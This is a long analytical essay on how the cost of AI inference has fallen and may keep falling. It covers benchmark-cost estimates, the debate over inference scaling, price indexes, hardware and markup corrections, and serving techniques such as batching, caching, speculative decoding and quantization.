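The fall in cost is much larger on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the ARC-AGI puzzle test. *Imagine if the price of oil dropped 300-fold in a single year* (Ghauri, 2025) compares two entries on the leaderboard of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. An early version of o3 scored about 75% at a cost of roughly $200, and GPT-5.1 matched that score a year later for $0.67. This fall of about 300 times depends on a very high starting cost, since the early o3 used millions of tokens. It mostly reflects how inefficient the first solution was, and is weak evidence of how fast costs will fall from $0.67.

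### Whether the high cost of new capabilities lasts

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of a record score rises by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, but they base this on only five to seven record-holding models per benchmark. To estimate how much models would have improved without the extra spending, they added the cost of the run to a regression of scores on time.

On GPQA Diamond, frontier scores rose by 1.30 logits a year, or by 0.68 after controlling for cost. Starting from a score of 50%, those rates lead to scores of 79% and 66% after a year. So about 48% of the progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending, compared with only 12% on SWE-bench Verified and 14% on AIME.

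Ord thinks high costs will persist because progress is moving from training on ever more text, a one-off expense, to making models think for longer, which adds to the cost of every use. According to Epoch AI, he estimated the trade-off from a chart that OpenAI published for o1. A hundred times more computation at inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. A hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, so each tenfold increase in training added roughly half as many points. At half the slope, a gain of 60 points takes four tenfold increases instead of two, so Ord concluded that matching 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. That figure is very sensitive to the slope, and using a training gain of 33 points instead of 30 lowers it to about 4,300.

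Ord also looked at what models cost on tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, counted in the time a human would need. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per attempt. At its limit of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 per hour, or about $525 per attempt, and failed half the time. By the cost-of-pass formula, a success would cost about $1,050, more than a human would charge.

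Jean-Stanislas Denain, who wrote Epoch AI's reply to Ord, expects the initial cost of a new capability to fall quickly. Smaller models come to match larger ones, and later models often need fewer tokens, as in the FrontierMath example. Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Denain very roughly estimates that the overall cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

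He also thinks Ord reads too much into the o1 chart, which has few data points and no numbers on its computation axes. Better training methods can change the slope. In one comparison of two methods on similar tests, the better one gained more than twice as much from extra training, though at a far smaller scale than o1 or o3.

The cost-adjusted estimates give Denain some support. AIME and SWE-bench Verified scores rose almost as fast when cost was held constant, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning helped on those tests without directly raising inference costs. If so, reinforcement learning does more than let models write at greater length. But the GPQA Diamond results fit Ord's account better, and three benchmarks are too few to decide between the two.

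Denain concedes that the decline might slow. There is probably a minimum size below which a model can't do general work on its own, however well its developers train it. If capability stayed frozen for long enough, engineers looking for smaller models could reach this limit.

Ryan Greenblatt questions whether the dollar cost of a task is the right thing to compare in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. A model that completes a ten-hour task will usually cost more than one that completes a one-hour task, and so will a human. He therefore divides the AI's cost by the human's:

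relative cost = A / (wh)

where A is what the AI costs, w is the human's hourly wage and h is the number of hours the human would need. If A grows in proportion to h, the relative cost stays the same, and Greenblatt doesn't count the higher bill as inference scaling. He reserves that term for gains that come from spending more relative to a human.

In his account, a model's cost grows in proportion to the length of the task up to some point and much faster after that. He suggests that in fields where answers are easy to check, doubling the length of task a model can do might take eight times the computation. Cost would then grow with the cube of task length and relative cost with the square, so doubling the length would quadruple the relative cost. Ord's figures for GPT-5 are close to this. The longer task was 2.7 times the length of the shorter one and cost about 25 times as much, which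 implies that cost grew with length to the power of about 3.3.

The two positions are therefore compatible for a single model near its limit, but Greenblatt and Ord disagree about what happens when a new model comes out. Greenblatt suspects that in 2025 new models mostly did longer tasks at the same low fraction of the human cost, which could continue for a long time without making AI more expensive than people. He allows for exceptions, such as the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably cost much more relative to human labour. His view of 2025 is a judgement, since the data in his graphs are invented for illustration.

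The questions on a fixed benchmark such as GPQA Diamond don't get longer, so the human cost of completing it stays the same. When the AI cost of a record score rises, it therefore also rises relative to the human cost, which is what Greenblatt calls inference scaling. The AI cost started low, though. If an expert earning $60 an hour took half an hour per question, each question would cost $30, or 100 times what o3 cost per question when it scored 75%. If the AI cost rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, it would match the expert's cost in 19 months to four years.

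METR's tasks could be a better test because they vary in length. If the cost of the longest tasks that new models can do grows faster than the length of those tasks, Ord is right about where the gains come from. Denain could still be right that the same tasks become cheap afterwards. If capability is frozen, the cost at that point determines how many researchers one can afford at first, and the decline in cost that Denain describes determines how quickly that number grows.

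### A price index per task

Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task across the whole market, using the same kind of quality-adjusted index as for tokens. Zhu defines the price of a task as a model's token price multiplied by the number of output tokens the model needs for a fixed set of tests.

In the first version of the paper, from August 2026, Zhu concluded that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. The claim appeared in the abstract, next to the main result on token prices. Zhu withdrew it in the November version, which gives three estimates that differ in how many months of data each regression uses.

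| Regression | Period of the index | Annual change in log price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month windows | Sept 2025 to July 2026 | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| Thirteen-month windows | Mar 2026 to July 2026 | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |
| All months together | Apr 2025 to July 2026 | +0.31 | −0.61 to +1.45 |

Taken at face value, the seven-month windows show the price of a task more than doubling in a year, and the thirteen-month windows show it falling by 38%. All three intervals include zero. The index can't begin until its first window is full, so the thirteen-month version covers only four monthly changes. Its central estimate is a fall of about 15% over those four months, which Zhu converts to the yearly rate of 38%.

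The main weakness is the token counts. Artificial Analysis measured them once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applies each model's count to all the earlier months, including the roughly two-thirds of observations from before July. If a model used more or fewer tokens for the same work in 2025, the index doesn't reflect the difference.

The number of tokens a task uses may well change even when the name of the model doesn't. An index of coding output from Claude Opus 4.6 followed 5,851 real sessions from 5 February to 15 April 2026. It tracks the tokens needed for each type of engineering event, much as a consumer price index tracks the price of groceries, and those token counts rose over the ten weeks. TWIML AI's *Do AI Tokenomics Matter More Than Model Benchmarks?*, an interview with Christopher Potts of Stanford and the company Bigspin, links to a follow-up called *The Mystery of Opus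 4.6's Sudden Tokenflation*. Changes in the model's behaviour could explain the rise, but so could harder requests or changes to the software around the model.

Zhu treats the faster decline in quality-adjusted token prices as the paper's main finding and leaves open whether completed work has become cheaper across the market. The per-task prices cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Emberson and Roodman's data, so they can't be used to test the estimated 13-fold annual decline. Zhu recommends measuring token counts every month to settle the question.

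## How much of the decline is efficiency

To estimate how many more copies of a model a fixed stock of chips can run, one has to separate efficiency from the other causes of falling prices. The price of a result is a product of three terms:

price per result = markup × cost of chip time × chip time per result

The markup is the provider's price divided by its cost. Chip time means hours on one standard chip, so a new chip that does twice the work for the same money halves the cost of chip time.

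Suppose the price of a task falls 12-fold in a year because markups halve, chip time gets 1.5 times cheaper and each task needs a quarter of the chip time. A customer with a fixed budget can buy 12 times as many tasks, but someone with a fixed number of chips can run only four times as many. After a second such year, the customer can buy 144 times as many tasks as at the start and the chip owner can run 16 times as many.

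Chip time is a better unit here than the number of arithmetic operations. Some software improvements, such as storing numbers with fewer bits or scheduling requests better, let a chip finish more tasks in the same time without reducing the operations each task needs. The owner of the chips benefits from these improvements as well as from those that reduce operations.

### The MIT estimate

Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the third term, efficiency. They reran their regression of benchmark cost on score and date using only open-weight models, where competition should keep the markup small. Among open-weight models on the price-performance frontier, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on OTIS Mock AIME. They then divided by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, which left 3.2 and 3.3. Their headline estimate that efficiency improves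 by a factor of about 3 a year comes from these figures.

The estimate of competition's effect is the rate of decline for closed-weight models divided by the rate for open-weight ones. The table uses the rate for all frontier models in place of the closed-weight rate, which probably makes the estimate a little too small.

| Annual factor | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Total price decline | 5.3 | 11.7 |
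| Thinner markups | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Efficiency | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The efficiency factors for the two benchmarks are almost the same, so nearly all of the difference between the benchmarks is attributed to competition. That is odd, because a provider charges the same price per token for chemistry and algebra questions, so thinner markups should lower the cost of both benchmarks by similar amounts. Perhaps the computation needed to solve mathematics problems fell faster for proprietary models than for open-weight ones, in which case some of the 2.5 attributed to competition is efficiency. The difference could also be noise.

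The statistical uncertainty is large. After the hardware correction, the 90% interval for the annual factor is 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 7.9 on AIME. Someone with a fixed stock of chips could double the number of copies they run every four months at a factor of 7.9, but would need about two years at 1.4. These intervals don't account for uncertainty in the hardware correction or in how well open-weight prices track costs.

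There is no such estimate for SWE-bench Verified, because almost all the models with usable results on it are proprietary. The figure of 3 therefore comes from science questions and competition mathematics. Applying it to software work is an extrapolation, and applying it to research is a larger one.

### The hardware correction

Gundlach and colleagues take the cost of a given amount of chip performance to fall by 30% a year, which means a dollar buys 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as much performance after a year. They cite Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, whose title gives 30% as the yearly gain in performance per dollar. A 30% gain is a factor of 1.3, which lowers the cost by only 23%.

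This looks like a slip, but it hardly matters. Dividing by 1.3 raises the efficiency estimates to 3.5 and 3.6.

More importantly, both numbers may be a poor fit for the period of the MIT data, April 2024 to November 2025. In newer data on chip sales, Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024. After that, performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market, and chips sold in 2025 offered 91% more performance per dollar than those sold in 2024.

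| Hardware factor | Basis | Efficiency, GPQA Diamond | Efficiency, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | Rahman's title | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 1.43 | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 1.49 | Epoch AI, average for 2023 to 2025 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 1.91 | Epoch AI, 2025 chips against 2024 chips | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The last row probably overstates the hardware gain. Companies that host models keep older chips running alongside new ones, so their average costs fall more slowly than the cost of performance on the newest chips. Epoch AI also uses each chip's theoretical peak performance, and real workloads may gain more or less, depending on factors such as memory bandwidth. Still, the true hardware factor for these 19 months could easily have been above 1.43, which would put efficiency somewhat below 3.

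Both hardware series use purchase prices adjusted for inflation, while token prices are not adjusted. Removing the adjustment only lowers Epoch AI's figure from 49% to 45%.

### Whether open-weight prices track costs

The estimate of 3 depends much more on which models go into the regression. When all the open-weight models are included, rather than only those on the frontier, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of 1.2 a year. The 90% interval runs from 0.6 to 2.4, which includes no change and a substantial rise in cost. On AIME the factor is 2.7.

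After the hardware correction, the GPQA Diamond figure becomes 0.85, which would mean that open-weight models needed about 18% more computation each year to reach the same score. By the same arithmetic, competition contributed most to the decline, by a factor of about 3.1 a year. On this benchmark, Gundlach and colleagues' conclusion that efficiency contributed most therefore holds only for frontier models.

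The frontier is the more sensible group for someone who owns chips, since nobody has to run a model that another one beats on both cost and score. But looking only at the frontier tends to make the measured decline steeper. As a guide to the best available efficiency, 1.2 is probably too low and 3 may be too high.

Open-weight prices can also be misleading because a host may sell below cost to win customers. A constant discount of 20% below cost doesn't affect the rate of decline, but a discount that grows from nothing to 50% in a year would halve prices with no gain in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues removed prices of zero, but a promotional price of one cent would have stayed in.

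Prices also depend on speed. A host can serve more customers per chip if each of them waits longer, so a token may be cheap because it is slow. OpenAI, for example, charges twice the standard price for GPT-5.6 Sol's Fast mode, which runs up to 2.5 times as fast, according to *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a July 2026 post on the company's developer forum. Gundlach and colleagues use the cheapest host for each model to make prices more comparable, but the cheapest host in 2025 may not have been as fast as the cheapest one in 2024.

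Gundlach and colleagues also left out price increases caused by a cheap host dropping an old model. This is reasonable, but it could bias the trend if some of those increases came from higher costs, because the data still include all the decreases.

In an earlier version of the work, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues handled hardware differently. They compared the prices of old and new models at roughly the same time, in mid-2025, instead of following prices over time. All the hosts then had access to the same generation of hardware, so they did not need to correct for hardware separately. They grouped open-weight models by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and looked at the cheapest in each group. Prices fell by a factor of 7 to 28 a year, with a geometric mean of about 12. A regression on a wider range of models gave a factor of 3 to 4 a year.

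These are prices per token, so they miss the extra tokens that reasoning models write, which may be why the upper figure is so much higher than the later estimate. The method can also understate efficiency gains, because comparing the prices of a 2023 model and a 2025 model on the same day won't show savings from better serving software that makes both equally cheaper to run. The low end of the range agrees with the later estimate of about 3, but in both versions, following only the cheapest models gives a much faster decline than averaging over many.

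### Energy per answer

Measuring electricity is one way to avoid the problems with prices. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested models small enough to run on a personal computer or workstation on more than a million chat and reasoning questions. They divided each model's average accuracy by the average power the chip drew, then compared the best pairing of model and chip from each year. The power in the last column is the accuracy divided by this ratio.

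| Year | Model | Chip | Success rate | Accuracy per watt | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

Accuracy per watt rose by a factor of 5.3 over the two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware. Gundlach and colleagues cite the 3.1 as similar to their own estimate of a factor of about 3 per year.

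The 3.1 can't be compared with an annual factor of 3 because it is a total for two years. It is equivalent to about 1.8 a year, whereas an annual factor of 3 would have produced a ninefold gain over the same period. The 3.1 is also the 2025 success rate divided by the 2023 one (71.3/23.2), which means the newer model got three times as many questions right. It doesn't measure the gain at fixed capability, which depends on how much computation a 2025 model would need to match Mixtral's 23.2%.

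The 1.7 for hardware has a similar problem. It is the ratio of the two power figures (293/171), and the model changed along with the chip. The Quadro was also old by 2023 (its Nvidia data sheet is from March 2019), so the comparison covers more than two years of hardware progress.

Watts measure the rate at which a chip uses energy, and a chip that finishes sooner uses less energy per answer even at the same power. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore also report accuracy per joule, which rose 18-fold. They attribute a factor of 3.1 to models and 5.9 to hardware. If these figures were calculated the same way as those for watts, the energy for each attempted answer fell about sixfold and the energy for each correct answer about 18-fold. They give the period as 16 months in one place and two years in another, so the 18-fold gain works out to either 8.7-fold or 4.2-fold a year.

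Their results allow one rough comparison at fixed capability. Qwen3-4B, one of the 2025 models, had a success rate of 49.3%, about the same as Llama 3.1 8B's 48.7% in 2024. It has half as many parameters, so each token needs about half the computation. However, Qwen3 writes out its reasoning on the harder questions, so it probably saved less computation per answer and may have saved none.

The energy study also tested one question at a time, as on a personal computer. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran 64 questions at once on an Nvidia B200, a data-centre chip, accuracy per joule was 11 to 20 times higher than with one. Even an energy measurement therefore depends heavily on how the operator uses the chip. The study is poor evidence for or against the MIT figure because that figure reflects commercial hosts, which serve many customers at once.

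### Prices and efficiency in 2026

The cost of renting chips rose in 2026, although newer chips had been offering more performance per dollar of purchase price. The cloud company CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25% in July, according to The Signal (2026), a newsletter that summarises other outlets' reports. Sellers of short-term computing capacity quoted around $40 million a year per megawatt. A year earlier, the market had expected $10 million to $15 million. Many buyers don't pay these short-term rates, since Amazon's cloud business sells most of its AI computing on five-year contracts.

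When chip rents rise, correcting for hardware prices increases the estimated efficiency gain. Suppose a host keeps its markup constant and halves its token price in a year when chip rents rise 25%. The chip time per token must have fallen by a factor of 2.5. An analyst who assumed that hardware had become 1.43 times cheaper would estimate an efficiency gain of only 1.4 times. Someone who already owns chips gets the full 2.5-fold gain and doesn't pay the higher rent.

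More expensive memory would have a similar effect. Saad-Falcon and colleagues warn that lasting increases in memory prices could slow the arrival of larger models on local machines, although those models would need no more computation than before.

Some price changes had no obvious connection to cost. The Signal reports that DeepSeek released the finished version of V4-Pro on 13 August at $0.87 per million output tokens. Three days later, it began charging $1.98 at off-peak times and $3.96 at peak times. Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash the same week at half price, with the full price due to take effect on 1 January 2027. An efficiency estimate based on these prices would vary with the hour or month in which they were recorded.

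Markups also changed a lot, and Anthropic's grew. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company's filing shows that it had $1.16 billion in revenue in the first half of 2025 and spent $1.02 billion serving customers. A year later, it had $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion serving them. The share of revenue left after serving costs rose from 12% to 85%.

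Revenue per dollar of serving cost thus rose sixfold, from $1.14 to $6.84. If Anthropic had charged the same for a given piece of work in both years, its cost of doing that work would have fallen to a sixth, and a price index would have shown no change. The real gain in efficiency could be quite different, because customers may have moved to models with higher margins, or Anthropic may have filled chips that had been idle. The company also says that demand exceeded its available computing capacity, and a shortage lets a seller charge more. Ramp's figures are consistent with this. Businesses paid Anthropic nearly twice as much per token as they paid OpenAI all year, which Kharazian takes as a sign of some pricing power, as Roytburg reports.

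The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) also reports from the same filing that computing and infrastructure costs fell from 201% of revenue to 55%. Most of that spending went on training, research and internal use, so the ratio is a poor measure of what it costs to answer a customer.

Anthropic's price cuts in September may track its costs more closely. The company says Opus 5.5 lowered customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through lower prices and better efficiency, "while preserving our margins". If so, Anthropic's own cost per task also fell by about 40%, or a factor of 1.7.

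OpenAI's cuts in July are the clearest case of a price falling faster than efficiency improved. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% three weeks after its launch, and cut the price of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% at the same time. OpenAI said that its models had helped optimise its own software, which cut serving costs by 20%. It also said that token generation had become more than 15% more efficient.

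A 20% cut in costs is a factor of 1.25. If the gain in generating tokens is additional, the two multiply to about 1.44. An 80% price cut is a factor of 5, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 unexplained. Part of that could be earlier savings that OpenAI hadn't yet passed on, and the rest a thinner margin. Axios points to pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI's finance chief later said that Luna cost less than some of them. Amazon, which also sells access to the models, cut its prices by the same percentages on the same day, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026). Amazon described the cuts as in line with OpenAI's and didn't mention any savings of its own.

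According to The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*, OpenAI says that a task that cost a dollar on the leading models of a year earlier costs about 6 cents on Luna after the July cut. At Luna's original price, the same task would have cost about 30 cents. The cut therefore raised the one-year decline from 3.3-fold to 17-fold in a day, and at most a small part of that increase came from better software.

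In July, OpenAI left the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most powerful model, unchanged. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited September's lower prices for the GPT-6 versions of Sol and Luna to improvements in inference and caching (storing earlier work for reuse). If the July software gains also applied to Sol, OpenAI could run more copies of it on the same chips from the start, while customers waited almost two months for a lower price.

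## Running the same model more cheaply

A provider can cut the chip time an answer takes by switching to a model that needs less computation, or by running the same model more efficiently. Gundlach and colleagues made this distinction in their earlier work, separating the number of parameters needed for a given score from the cost of running each parameter. Running a model more efficiently leaves its abilities almost unchanged, so these improvements fit the assumption that capability stays fixed well. One can also calculate their limits from the hardware.

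### What a token costs

A language model first reads the prompt, processing all its tokens at once, and then writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. In both phases, each token takes about two arithmetic operations (a multiplication and an addition) per active parameter, meaning a parameter the model uses for that token. In an ordinary "dense" model, all parameters are active.

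The chip also has to fetch the model's parameters, or weights, from memory, and when the model is writing, this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. To write one token for one user, the chip fetches every weight and uses it once, whereas when processing a thousand-token prompt it can use each weight a thousand times per fetch.

A third cost comes from attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. It represents every earlier token by lists of numbers called keys and values. The model stores these in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them, but the chip must read a user's whole cache to generate each new token.

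For short prompts, where the cache is negligible, Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time of one writing step as

step time = max(pN / B, 2Nb / C)

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the bytes per second that the chips can read from memory, b the number of requests they serve together (the batch size), and C the operations per second they can do. The first term is the time to read the weights, and the second is the time for the arithmetic. The chips do both at once, so a step takes as long as the slower of the two. Each step writes one token per request, so the cost of a token is the cost of the step divided by b.

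A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits (2 bytes) each has 140 GB of weights. If it runs on eight Nvidia H100 chips, which each read 3.35 TB a second, the chips together read 26.8 TB a second, and one pass over the weights takes 5.2 milliseconds. At the rate Erdil assumes, $2 an hour per chip, the eight chips rent for $16 an hour, so a single user's tokens cost about $23 per million.

With 64 users, the chips still read the weights only once per step. The arithmetic takes 1.1 milliseconds at the H100's peak of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, well within the 5.2 milliseconds it takes to read the weights. The step costs the same as before but produces 64 tokens, so the cost falls to about $0.36 per million tokens.

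Larger batches keep lowering the cost until the two times are equal, at b = pC/(2B), which is about 295 users here. The cost is then about $0.08 per million tokens. Adding more users beyond that point makes everyone wait longer without lowering the cost further.

These figures leave out the time the chips spend exchanging results. Erdil's rough formula for it adds about 1.2 milliseconds per step for a model with 80 layers, which lowers the speed for each user from 191 to 156 tokens a second. Erdil reports that in 2024 the fastest host of Llama 3 70B on Nvidia chips delivered a similar speed, about 150 tokens a second, at $0.90 per million tokens. At that price, about 32 users would cover the cost of the eight chips in the example.

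Cache reads cost more when the text is long. Llama 3 70B stores about 0.33 MB of keys and values per token, so a user with 8,000 tokens has a 2.6 GB cache. Reading it adds about $0.43 per million tokens written. Batching doesn't reduce this cost, because each user has a separate cache. With 64 such users, the total cost is about $0.80 per million tokens instead of $0.36.

Reading a prompt is much cheaper per token than writing a response. The eight chips can read a 1,000-token prompt in about 18 milliseconds, but they need over five seconds to write 1,000 tokens. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of input tokens was falling almost twice as fast as the price of output tokens. AI systems that do research write long chains of reasoning, so their costs would mainly follow the slower decline in output prices.

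### Keeping the batch full

The simplest way to serve 64 requests together is to start them all at once and wait for the longest answer to finish. If the longest answer has 2,000 tokens and the average has 500, each place in the batch is empty for three-quarters of the time on average. Continuous batching admits a new request as soon as an old one finishes, which in this example could raise output up to fourfold. *DualScale* (2026), a paper on saving energy in serving, describes how the server then interleaves reading new prompts with writing the answers already under way.

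Gundlach and colleagues point out that the technique needs enough traffic. With only eight users at a time, the chips in the example produce tokens at $2.90 per million. A large population of AI researchers working in parallel could easily supply enough requests, but the chips might not have enough memory for all their caches.

The eight chips hold 640 GB, which leaves 500 GB after the weights. Older serving software reserved one continuous block of memory for each request, large enough for the longest answer the request might produce. With room for 8,000 tokens reserved per request, about 190 requests fit in memory at once. If they use only 2,000 tokens on average, three-quarters of the reserved memory is wasted.

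*Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) applied a solution from operating systems. Paged attention divides the cache into small blocks that each hold a fixed number of tokens, and puts them wherever there is space. As an answer grows, the software assigns it another block without moving the existing ones to a larger space (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). The 2023 paper's serving software, vLLM, wasted almost no cache memory and handled 2 to 4 times as much work as the best earlier systems, with no change in accuracy.

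Paged attention saves money mainly by making room for larger batches, so its factor of 2 to 4 is part of the gain from batching, not an additional multiplier. A server that already had room for a batch of 295 short requests would gain little from paged attention.

Measured gains from batching are smaller than the formula implies. The 11- to 20-fold gain in Saad-Falcon and colleagues' energy study came from a batch of 64. In the example, a batch of that size cuts the cost 64-fold.

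### Reading prompts

With paged attention, different requests can share blocks of cache. This makes prompt caching possible. The provider stores the keys and values of text that many requests begin with, such as instructions or a codebase, so the model processes that text only once.

Caching can save a lot for agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps and typically resend the whole history at each one. Suppose each of 50 steps adds 1,000 tokens. Without caching, the model processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and so on, totaling 1.275 million. With caching, it processes 50,000. For n equal steps, caching reduces the total by a factor of (n + 1)/2, or 25.5 here. At $0.08 per million tokens, the cost falls from 10 cents to 0.4 cents.

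Caching does not lower the cost of writing new tokens, because the chip still has to read the cached history for each one. In the example, the cache for a 50,000-token history also takes up 16 GB, even while the agent is waiting for an experiment to finish. During that wait, the provider has to keep the cache in expensive memory, move it somewhere slower, or discard it and pay to process the history again.

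Reading prompts and writing answers interfere with each other when they share a chip. For example, a long new prompt can delay every answer the chip is writing. Newer systems therefore read prompts on one group of machines and write answers on another, sending the cache from the first group to the second. *DistServe* (2024) reported that this cut the cost per query by a factor of up to 7.4.

That figure counts only requests served within set limits on waiting time. Live customer chat may need such limits, but an AI running experiments overnight probably doesn't, so much of the gain might not apply to research labour.

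Splitting reading and writing between separate machines can even hurt performance. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) tested one reading machine paired with one writing machine and found that reasoning models ran worse than when both machines did both jobs. These models write so much that the reading machine was largely idle, and sending the cache between machines took extra time. However, vLLM supported only this one-to-one split at the time, and a provider that assigned most of its machines to writing might still benefit from separating the two jobs.

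### Speculative decoding

If the chip has arithmetic capacity to spare, a large model can check several proposed tokens in about the time it takes to write one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, turned this into a way of writing faster:

1. A small, fast draft model writes the next k tokens.
2. The large model computes, in one step, the probabilities it would have given to tokens at each of those positions.
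3. Working from left to right, the software accepts or rejects each drafted token by comparing the two models' probabilities.
4. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement and discards the rest of the draft. If it accepts the whole draft, the large model adds one more token.

Each check therefore produces between 1 and k + 1 tokens. If every drafted token has the same chance a of acceptance, independently of the others, the expected number is

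1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and k = 4, this is about 3.4 tokens per check.

Drafting also takes time. If a draft-model step takes a fraction c of the time of a large-model step, the speed-up is the expected number of tokens divided by 1 + kc. At c = 0.05, this reduces the speed-up from 3.4 to 2.8. Longer drafts soon stop helping, because each extra token adds drafting time and, as *Teaching Diffusion to Speculate Left-to-Right* (2026) notes, later tokens in a draft are typically less likely to be accepted.

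The acceptance rule ensures that the output has the same probability distribution as text generated by the large model alone. Let p(x) be the large model's probability for token x and q(x) the draft model's. The software accepts a drafted x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). After a rejection, it draws the replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)), so it chooses only tokens that are less probable under the draft model than under the large one.

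For example, suppose the large model would write "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, while the draft model proposes "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%. The software accepts three-quarters of the "yes" proposals, which gives "yes" 60% of the time, and every "no", which gives "no" 20% of the time. It replaces the rejected 20% with "no", bringing "no" to 40%. In general, if the large model gives token x probability p(x) and the draft model gives it q(x), the probability that x is proposed and accepted is min(p(x), q(x)). Replacements add the rest, so the total probability of x is p(x).

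A bad draft model therefore makes the method slower but doesn't change the output. Leviathan and colleagues made translation 1.25 times faster even when the draft model was a simple table of which word tends to follow which. With proper draft models, they made an 11-billion-parameter model 2 to 3 times faster. In *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023), Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues reported a 2- to 2.5-fold speed-up for DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

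Some later variants no longer guarantee that the output follows the large model's probabilities exactly. *Efficient Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes accepting more drafted tokens where the large model's predictions are uncertain. This saves time, but one would have to test whether capability has stayed the same.

Rejected tokens waste arithmetic. Even if drafting took no computation, the number of operations would rise by a factor of (k + 1) divided by the expected number of tokens, which is 5/3.4, or about 1.5, in the example. The extra operations don't raise the cost per token while the chip is waiting for memory, but they do once the batch is large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

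### Storing numbers with fewer bits

Quantization reduces the memory each weight needs. A weight stored in 4 bits can take only 16 different values, so the software has to choose those values well. The usual method spaces them evenly over a range:

s = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

where s is the scaling factor, or the distance between neighbouring values, and b here is the number of bits. The software stores each weight as a whole number of steps and multiplies by s to recover an approximation.

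If the weights run from −0.8 to 0.7, 4 bits can represent them in steps of 0.1, and rounding changes no weight by more than 0.05. But adding a single weight of 6.7 widens the steps to 0.5, and every weight between −0.25 and 0.25 is rounded to zero. Such outliers are the main difficulty in quantization. A common remedy is to give every group of 128 weights its own scaling factor, so an outlier reduces precision only in its own group. If each factor takes 16 bits, this adds an eighth of a bit per weight.

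Better methods also reduce the error from rounding. GPTQ adjusts each layer's weights to compensate for it. AWQ runs sample text through the model to find the weights that matter most, then rescales them so that they lose less precision. Other methods apply a rotation to the numbers, which spreads each outlier over many of them.

All of these methods can work on a finished model. Quantization-aware training instead simulates the rounding while the model trains, so the weights adapt to it. This usually gives better results, but the training costs money.

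Quantizing only the weights reduces memory reads but not arithmetic, because the chip converts the weights back to 16 bits before it multiplies. To speed up the arithmetic, a provider must also quantize the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes for each token. On an H100, 8-bit arithmetic has twice the peak rate of 16-bit arithmetic.

In the 70-billion-parameter example, 8-bit weights take up 70 GB, so a step takes 2.6 milliseconds. A million tokens cost about $11.60 when serving one user and $0.18 when serving 64 at once. With 4-bit weights, the costs are $5.80 and $0.09.

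### How much accuracy low precision costs

There is good evidence that models can run at 8 bits with little loss of accuracy. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested reasoning models on mathematics, science and programming. With the best method for each model, using 8-bit weights, activations and cache reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, even for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

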